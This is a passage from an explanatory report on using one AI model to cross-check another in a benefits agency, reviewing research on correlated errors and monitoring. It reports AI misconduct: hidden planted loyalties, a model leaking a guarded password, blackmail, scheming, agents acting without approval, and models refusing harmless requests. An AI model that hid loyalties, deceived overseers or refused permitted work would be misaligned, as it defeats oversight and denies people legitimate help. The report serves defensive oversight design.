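A secret loyalty of the kind Forethought describes combines several of these difficulties. It may affect very few decisions, and those decisions may look normal. Whoever planted it also has reason to keep it hidden until it matters, whereas an accidental fault appears wherever its cause applies. Months of agreement between A and B could therefore mean either that A is sound or that A has a secret loyalty but has not yet had occasion to act on it.

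In one respect, comparing models is a better way to detect a hidden loyalty than to detect accidental faults. Whoever planted the loyalty in A would find it hard to plant it in B as well, like the saboteur in Avizienis's argument, unless they have influence over both developers or one model helped to build the other. B may therefore lack A's loyalty even if the two share many ordinary faults, and the models should disagree if A ever acts on it.

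The usefulness of that disagreement depends on what the loyalty makes A do. Suppose A approves borderline applications from one politician's home district that it would refuse from elsewhere. The agency could find this by counting disagreements by district, but only if somebody thought to do so. A loyalty that affects a single decision in a crisis would leave no pattern. The comparison would have to detect that decision, and a person with little time to investigate would have to take one unexplained disagreement seriously enough to block it.

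There is little direct evidence on whether comparing models would reveal hidden loyalties. The models that Lynch and colleagues tested formed their objections from what they read during the task, and nobody had planted a loyalty for another model to find. Until experiments test for planted loyalties, an institution that fears hidden ones shouldn't count a clean comparison record as strong evidence against them. It can limit what any one model does without a person's approval, which helps even if a loyalty never shows.

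### Three questions to answer in advance

The agency can't list every way A might be misaligned, but it can write down the faults that worry it most and ask three questions about each.

1. Would the fault change an output that the agency records? If A might mislead applicants in its letters, the agency has to keep the letters and have B write its own. If A can change applicants' files, the agency needs a log of the changes as well as A's summary of them. A fault that affects nothing on record is outside the reach of any comparison, however good Model B is.

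2. Would it recur? A fault that affects ten files a day gives caseworkers 300 examples in a month, enough for them to notice what the files have in common. One that appears twice a year gives them almost nothing to generalise from. For faults like that, the agency has to treat each disagreement as a possible emergency or make the decision reversible, and it can afford the first option only for a small class of important decisions.

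3. Would a sound model plausibly have acted otherwise? The agency can find out by writing 20 imaginary files on which the fault would matter and asking several experienced caseworkers to decide them separately. If the caseworkers split, two sound models could split as well, and only a long run of cases would show a bias. If they all reject the decision that a faulty A would make, a sound B should reject it too, and the agency can give B the same 20 files to see whether it does.

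## Measuring how often the models fail together

Suppose the agency gives several models 1,000 old files for which experienced caseworkers have worked out the right monthly payment. Every model is wrong on 50 of the files, and on 30 of those they all give the same wrong payment.

For detection, the problem is the 30 files on which the models give the same wrong payment, because nobody investigates when the answers match. On the other 20, the models give different wrong payments, so the comparison program flags the file and a caseworker can correct it. For redundancy, all 50 files are a problem, because switching models would still give a wrong payment. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of cases on which every model is wrong. Here it is 5%, while the rate of identical errors is 3%.

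The gap between the two rates depends on the form of the answer. If the models only approve or refuse, each case has only one wrong answer, so every joint failure is also an identical error. If they return a payment amount and the rule they applied, they can be wrong in different ways, so the agency will notice more of their joint failures.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates the two problems for a pair of models. It measures how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. Suppose A and B are the agency's only models, and at least one of them is wrong on 200 of the 1,000 files. Both are wrong on 50 of these (25%), and they give the same wrong answer on 30 of those 50 (60%). Comparing their answers would therefore miss the errors in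 30 of the 200 files, or 15%, which is the product of the two rates. Many studies measure only one of these rates, so a figure for "correlated errors" may be useful for assessing detection but of little use for assessing redundancy, or the reverse.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Long before language models existed, engineers argued about whether separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment testing this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

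Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million other cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had been tested on several million cases.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had found all involved programs from both universities, so they can't be explained by the programmers having taken the same class.

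Programs that share a fault may fail together rarely or often. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same case only eight times. Several programmers also forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The agency can therefore use a count of joint failures to measure how well B would have covered for A on the cases it tried, but the count can miss a fault that both models have.

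Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted their criticisms and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a later experiment at Avizienis's university, in which only one pair among 82 faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this team had counted faults without testing whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, did run that test on 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

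Part of the dispute was over whether to count cases in which the programs failed together but made different errors. One former student, Mark Joseph, argued against counting them because a set of programs gives a wrong result only when a majority make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has failed too. Joseph's count suits a system that can stop safely, such as the Swedish railway signals that turned red whenever two programs disagreed, while Knight and Leveson's suits a system that has to keep working. The agency can use Joseph's count as long as it has enough caseworkers for the disputed files.

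Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations assuming independence may overstate the benefit of separate versions, not that separate versions are useless. When Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents, the 48 programs that passed the initial tests failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Yet voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An unclear eligibility rule could mislead A and B in the same way even if the models had nothing in common, and the agency could fix that by rewriting the rule.

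### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question wrongly. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Two models choosing among those at random would pick the same one a third of the time, but the average pair did so 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

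Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would produce part of this excess. But comparing two models' answers won't reveal a mistake they both make, whatever the cause.

Using models from different developers helped only modestly. Among the 71 models, pairs from the same developer matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy made a bigger difference in this group, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. Among the 349 models, pairs matched 7 points more often if they came from the same developer, 8 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture, and 5 points more often if both were highly accurate.

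A buyer can't reliably tell from two models' names whether they will fail together. A Google model called text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, sold by the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in the smaller set, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The same researchers also simulated a task close to the agency's, in which up to 20 employers each ranked applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low everywhere, but an applicant whom one model misjudged would have had trouble finding another that judged them correctly.

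Raw agreement exaggerates the similarity of good models, because two accurate models mostly agree by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the formula

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

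where the expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. The observed agreement uses the probability that each model gives to every option, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

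They also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. B might be lenient in the same way if the agency asked it to review A's reasoning instead of deciding each file afresh.

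### How accuracy and correlation combine

Better models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as models become more alike. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates on false claims, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

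*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both models err on exactly the same cases. The same arithmetic works for the agency's yes-or-no decisions. Suppose it replaces both of its models with better ones that resemble each other more:

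| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 5% |
| Error correlation, ρ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both models wrong | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Share of A's errors that B exposes | 72% | 47.5% |

The newer pair is better for applicants, because A makes half as many mistakes and slightly fewer go unnoticed. But B is a worse check on A, because a larger share of A's mistakes now goes unnoticed. If A developed a new fault, the agency would have less reason to expect B to catch it.

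Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five collections of claims, using simple classifiers to judge each claim true or false from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate classifier in a pair. An agency therefore can't use ρ alone to choose between a Model B that is very different but error-prone and one that is more similar but accurate.

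Using different models still reduces shared failures more than varying the language or prompt given to one model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt, so running Model A twice with different instructions would be a weak substitute for adding Model B.

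Tieman and Markou offer a way to screen candidate models before caseworkers have marked any files. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better each pair's answers compressed together than separately, since texts that share patterns compress well together. On all ten separate tests, pairs with fewer shared patterns tended to choose the same wrong answer less often, though the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Under majority voting, sets of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable sets. The method can help an agency draw up a shortlist, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace a trial on the agency's own files.

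### What nine votes are worth

With more than two models, one can ask how many independent votes the set is worth. If *k* models' errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*. The average of *n* independent errors has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

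*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes.

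| Number of models | Effective votes if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.391 | If ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 1.25 |

As the number of models grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. An agency whose models resembled Kohli's would never have more than 2.6 effective votes, however many models it bought.

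The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, barely better than the best single judge, at 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Some items were harder for all the judges, but differences in difficulty explained at most a third of the shortfall on each of the three data sets Kohli tried. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

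All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of these, so all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong answers. Comparing the judges' answers would have flagged the 22 splits but missed the 29 unanimous errors, and no judge could have supplied the right answer to any of the 51.

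Some of these errors may be defensible, because "wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 people, and many of the items divided those people too. The effective number of votes describes how much averaging reduces error, but it doesn't predict how often every model is wrong. The judges erred on about 32% of items on average, so 2.2 independent votes would all be wrong about 8.6% of the time, whereas the judges were all wrong 5.1% of the time.

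### Why correlation cannot give the co-failure rate

For two models, the error rates and ρ are enough to calculate how often both are wrong. For three or more they are not. Suppose three models each decide 100 files, and compare two ways in which their errors could overlap:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Files each model gets wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Files any given pair both get wrong | 10 | 10 |
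| Error correlation, ρ | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Files all three get wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Files at least two get wrong | 10 | 30 |

In the first pattern, all three models get the same ten files wrong, and each model makes ten more mistakes on its own. In the second, each pair of models gets a different ten files wrong, and the third model gets those files right. Every statistic about single models and pairs is the same in both patterns, but β is 10% in the first and zero in the second. The second pattern is better if the agency investigates every disagreement, because every mistake produces one. It is worse if the majority decides, because two wrong models would outvote the right one on 30 files.

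Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the difference on 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, every model failed the same 17, so β was 5.2%. A system that selects one of these models' answers could have been right on at most 94.8% of the problems. Chen also fitted a standard statistical model to each model's error rate and to the overlap between every pair. This statistical model predicted a β of 2.3%, or about eight problems.

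Seventeen is a small number of problems, and Chen's 95% interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few mistakes in the answer key would also narrow the gap, because a problem with a wrong official answer looks the same as one that every model fails. Still, Chen found a similar excess on harder mathematics problems and on programming tasks. All the models probably fail on a few problems for a common reason, much as flawed training data would be a common cause of failure for the five misaligned models. Adding models reduces the other joint failures but not these, so a forecast based on pairs of models becomes less reliable as the set grows. An agency with three or more models should count the files on which all of them fail.

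The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions by multiple choice, they never all failed the same one. Chen then removed the options from some of the questions and asked for written answers, and every model failed the same 10 of the 79 questions that could be compared. With few options and dozens of models, at least one model usually guesses right. A low β on yes-or-no decisions is therefore weak evidence of redundancy, since a spare model that guessed right on one difficult file may be wrong on the next similar one.

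A correct answer from one of the models is useful only if the agency can tell which model gave it. Chen tested this on a smaller pool of 15 models. The best model answered 92.3% of the questions correctly, and a perfect selector would have reached 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, programs that read a question and choose a model to answer it. The most successful closed about 9% of that gap, with a margin of error that included zero. Another router, itself a language model, sent every question to the same model. Chen trained no routers for the full set of 67 models, so a better one may be possible there. In the smaller pool, the wording of a question did little to indicate which model would be right.

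### Why models share faults

Models can share faults because they were trained on some of the same text, were built from the same earlier model, or were developed with similar methods, such as training models to follow instructions and rewarding answers that people like. These explanations are plausible, but the studies of shared errors are observational, so they can't show how much each cause contributes. Separating the causes would require training models that differ in one respect at a time.

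A model can also pick up a fault by training on another model's outputs. If B's developer trained B on A's past decisions, B could learn to refuse incomplete files by imitating A. In principle, the developer could find A's refusals and remove them from the training data.

Removing the visible examples may not always be enough. In 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model with a trait such as an obsession with cats produced only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers became obsessed with cats too. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and they did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models, the general-purpose models from which developers make more specialised ones.

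Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest when that set was medium-sized and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on whether the student received similar instructions in training and testing. When traits do pass to the student, related ones may pass too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes clusters of traits in which a teacher with one trait can make a student show others.

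Subliminal learning is a concern for the agency mainly if A and B share a base model. The agency can ask B's developer which base model it used and whether it trained B on another model's outputs. The developer may decline to answer, and the near-identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 are a reason to run tests whatever the developer says.

### From wrong answers to misconduct

Most of these studies measure wrong answers to questions with known answers, and none measures how often two models are misaligned in the same way. A misaligned model may know the right answer and act otherwise, so its misconduct won't necessarily follow the same pattern as its mistakes. Two models could share many factual errors while only one has a secret loyalty, or they could get different questions wrong but both refuse incomplete files.

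The similar rates of blackmail and cheating across developers don't fill this gap either. Tieman and Markou point to a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. The attack shows agents failing together on a large scale, but not how a mixture of unrelated models would have behaved. Tieman and Markou leave tests of agents to future work.

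A direct measurement would need cases where a model could misbehave and people agree on what counts as misconduct. Each model would have to face the same cases several times, since its behaviour can vary from run to run, and the models should not be able to tell that they are being tested. The researchers would have to publish the results case by case. When two models misbehaved in the same case, they would also have to record whether both did the same thing, since comparing the models could catch the misconduct only if they did different things.

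Random samples contain few examples of rare misconduct, so it is more efficient to collect 100 cases in which A is known to have misbehaved and test B on them. If B behaves properly in all 100, the agency can be 95% confident that B would misbehave in no more than about 3% of such cases. This works only for misconduct that somebody has already found.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The agency could ask each model, in separate conversations, whether an applicant is eligible and whether the same applicant is ineligible. If both models say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake on one of them. In the researchers' tests, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the set of claims. It can't catch a shared error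 when both models are consistently wrong, and a model pursuing its own aim has good reason to answer consistently.

The agency can at least check how often both models make the error it already worries about. Suppose A is wrong on 60 of the 1,000 old files, B is wrong on 50, and both are wrong on 20. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on only three files. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.33, but B still exposes two-thirds of A's mistakes. Suppose also that 20 of A's 60 mistakes were refusals over a missing document, and that B made the same mistake on 18 of those files. For this fault, which matters most, B would expose only two of A's 20 errors, and switching from A to B would barely help applicants.

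## Comparing the models and deciding what to flag

So far, the agency's comparison program has checked only whether each model approved or refused the application. The agency could also compare the models' reasons, their actions, or the probability one model assigns to the other's answer. It could do this before launch or on live work, and on every file or only a sample. These choices affect which faults it can find and how many alarms its caseworkers have to read.

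### Decisions, reasons and actions

Final decisions are the easiest thing to compare, because a simple program can check whether they match. But two models can reach the same decision for different reasons. Suppose an applicant earns too much to qualify and has also left out a document that the agency already has. B refuses because of the income and A because of the document. The decisions match, so A's tendency shows only in its reasons. If each model has to choose the rule it applied from a numbered list, the program can compare the reasons just as easily. Free-text reasons are harder to compare, because somebody has to judge whether two differently worded explanations mean the same thing.

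A model's reasoning can also differ from what it does. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 had to guard a password. In its reasoning, the model identified the user's request as a trick and concluded that it should return an empty reply, but its actual reply contained the password. A program that compared only the reasoning would have recorded a success, so the agency should compare both the models' reasoning and their decisions.

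If the models can change records or send letters, the agency also needs to compare their actions. It is better to compare the results, such as which records changed and how much money went out, than to match the logs line by line. Two sound models may take the same steps in a different order, so matching logs would raise constant false alarms. B can't repeat A's actions in the live systems, since the applicant would be paid twice. Instead, B can work in a copy of those systems, or it can approve or reject each important action that A proposes. Asking for approval is simpler, but it shows B what A plans to do, and models tend to be lenient towards models that resemble them.

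### One model's surprise at another's answer

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The agency can therefore show B an answer from A and measure how likely B would have been to write the same thing. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use this to look for confident errors, where a model is wrong but its own uncertainty gives no warning. In their example, one model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model reads the answer and gives "1942" a low probability.

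The method has three steps:

1. Model A answers the question.
2. Model B reads the question and A's answer in a single pass, without writing anything. This gives the probability *p* that B would have assigned to each of the answer's *T* tokens.
3. A program calculates the score exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*), which Gorbett and Jana call cross-model perplexity.

If B assigns a probability of 0.8 to each token of a two-token answer, the score is 1.25. If it assigns 0.5 to the first token and 0.02 to the second, the score is 10, and the answer is worth checking.

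Gorbett and Jana tested seven small open models in various pairs. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions B's surprise averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for A's own uncertainty. They also compared it with two other ways of using B, on pairs in which B was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than A:

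| Type of question | B judges whether A is right | B's surprise at A's answer | B's own answer compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Trivia, with a passage to read | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Trivia, without a passage | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Asking B directly whether A was right was the least useful method on every type of question. Having B write its own answer was the most useful, though only barely on multiple choice. Measuring B's surprise at A's answer takes less compute, because B only has to read. That matters for long answers, but the agency would save almost no compute on a one-word decision, so B should keep deciding each file for itself.

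The program can't compare A's letters word for word, and measuring surprise could overlook an omitted paragraph because the score is an average over the whole text. If B gave a probability of 0.8 to each of a letter's 300 tokens, the score would be 1.25. If A ended the letter where B expected a paragraph on the right to appeal, and B gave that ending a probability of 0.001, the score would rise only to 1.28. The agency would do better to check directly that each letter contains the paragraph.

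The method also fails when B has the same knowledge gaps as A. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's trivia answers, it scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while using Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. On multiple-choice questions, a B that was merely different from A worked as well as a much more accurate one, but a stronger B did help on trivia with a passage.

Gorbett and Jana did not test cases where B was less accurate than A, and they warn that B may assign a low probability to a correct answer because of its wording. Even 0.73 is too low for finding rare errors. If ten of 10,000 answers were wrong, and the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the 100 highest scores would include, on average, less than one of the ten. These experiments also did not involve misconduct, to which B might assign a high probability if it would have done the same.

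### Comparing before launch or on live work

In a trial before launch, no applicant is waiting for a decision, so the caseworkers can study every disagreement. The agency can also include unusual files that might not turn up in a month of real work. However, the models may recognise that they are in a trial, and Anthropic accepts that "simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones". The trial is therefore best for choosing B and finding gaps in the rules. The agency still needs a live comparison, which can also pick up changes, for instance after A's developer updates the model.

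In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic compared models outside live work by each running its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some safeguards that sat outside the models and would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models.

The ranking changed from test to test. The Claude models were best at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

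Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for traits such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too easily), self-preservation and support for misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models in the exercise appeared seriously misaligned. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than o3 did.

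Some of the differences may have come from the tests. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for conversations that defeated OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude may have done well because it resists such attacks, or because the attacks exploited weaknesses particular to other models. Similarly, if the agency chose between A and B using only files that A had got wrong, B would almost certainly look better. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. OpenAI warns against drawing sweeping conclusions.

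The exchange did give each developer tests that it had not designed. OpenAI found these tests useful for less conventional situations, such as whistleblowing, which its own tests had not prioritised. The agency could get some of the same benefit by asking another agency to share its difficult files.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to testing each other's models again in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* that the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement under which neither would keep the other's data. The agreement would have covered only models already on sale, so the tests could not have found a fault before the public started using the model.

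The companies abandoned the deal after reaching the contract stage, according to a second-hand account in Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. The reasons are unknown, but Ehsan suggests two plausible obstacles. A tester could use a rival's answers to train its own model, and if a company released a model after a rival's written warning, there would be a record that it knew of the risk. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a joint body to set safety standards and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

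### When unclear rules cause the disagreement

Two sound models may disagree because their instructions conflict or are ambiguous. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to find these conflicts and ambiguities in a model specification, a developer's document on how its models should behave.

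The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and used three models to write, for each pair, a user request that brought the two values into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The models also rewrote each request in two slanted versions, each favouring one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, and the researchers kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

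Twelve models answered them. Five came from Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Sonnet and 4 Opus) and five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini). The other two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Because models give unreliable results when asked directly for a numerical score, the scoring had several steps:

1. For each scenario and value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes the value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6).
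2. A model matched each of the 12 real answers to the closest description, which gave its score.
3. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores, a measure of how widely they spread, for each of the two values. The larger of the two was the scenario's disagreement score.
4. A scenario counted as high-disagreement if this score was at least 1.5.

If the score is 1.5, at least two models are 3 or more points apart. Six models at 5 and six at 2 would score exactly 1.5, but eleven models at 5 and one at 0 would score only 1.38. The measure therefore works well for finding questions that divide the models into groups, but it can miss one misaligned model among eleven aligned ones. With only two models, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the agency would flag any gap of 3 points or more.

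At least two models differed substantially in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models did in over 70,000. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, and an answer failed unless most of them found it compliant. Each column below describes a random sample of 1,000 scenarios.

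| | All scenarios | High disagreement among the 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five OpenAI models pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The contrast was sharper when the researchers grouped scenarios by how much OpenAI's models disagreed. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the highest disagreement and 0.7% of those with the lowest. If the rules are clear, five very different answers should usually include an acceptable one, so when all five fail, the rules themselves are a likely cause. In one kind of scenario, a user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Helping would break the safety rules, and refusing would break the rule to "assume best intentions".

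The agency's rules could have the same defect. One rule might forbid refusing an application for lack of a document the agency already has, while another requires proof of income less than three months old. If the agency has a payslip from last year, A might refuse the application and B might approve it, and each could cite a rule. The agency should then rewrite the rules. Treating these files as evidence against A would waste the caseworkers' time and might lead the agency to withdraw a sound model.

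In the much larger group of scenarios where some of OpenAI's models passed and others failed, the models' disagreement appears to have separated good answers from bad ones. How often it did so depends on the judges, who agreed only moderately. On average, any two judges gave the same verdict on 72% of answers, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%.

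Most of the judges' disagreements came from interpreting the specification differently rather than overlooking something. For example, one user asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model provided one. The judge o3 found no false statements in the reply, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that omitting established theories made it unreliable. A clearer rule would help the judges as well as the models they judge, though the agency will still need a procedure for deciding which judge is right.

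### Models that stand apart, and models that fail together

Looking only for high disagreement scores can miss cases where a single model differs from the rest, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for outliers, which are answers at least 4 points away from those of at least nine of the other 11 models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. Grok 4 more often complied with requests that other models refused. For example, it told an undecided voter to vote for Kamala Harris, although a model should stay politically neutral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused harmless requests, such as one to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father.

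A model whose answer differs from the others' is worth investigating, but it may be more cautious than they are, or it may be right. More capable models aren't always right either. When a user asked for code that used "unsafe", a standard feature of the programming language Rust, larger models refused, while smaller ones recognised that the request was harmless.

The difference may come from a separate filter rather than the model itself. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless questions about biology because Anthropic had added such a filter. If A's refusals had the same cause, the agency might be able to have the filter adjusted without replacing A. With only two models, the agency can't tell which one is unusual, but it could find out by sending a small sample of files to several other models each month.

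Comparing models did not help when they all failed in the same way. OpenAI's five models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusal broke rules in OpenAI's specification about presenting any point of view, but it fit the rules on factual accuracy, and some people would think the models were right. Either way, a program looking for disagreement would not have flagged it.

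Even a low rate of joint failures like these can add up to many failures. Suppose the models disagree on 4% of the agency's 10,000 files, and every model fails on 9.7% of the disputed files and 0.7% of the rest. About 39 joint failures would be among the disputed files and 67 among the files that nobody reviews. The agency's rates will differ, but this is another reason to sample the files on which the models agree.

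The stress test is a limited guide to real work. Its scenarios were artificial and designed to be difficult, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that taking the values from Claude's conversations and relying mainly on Claude models as judges may have biased the results. They also say that differences in models' training data and methods cause disagreement, as do unclear specifications. These limits don't weaken the advice to check the rule before blaming the model.

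### How many alarms the caseworkers can handle

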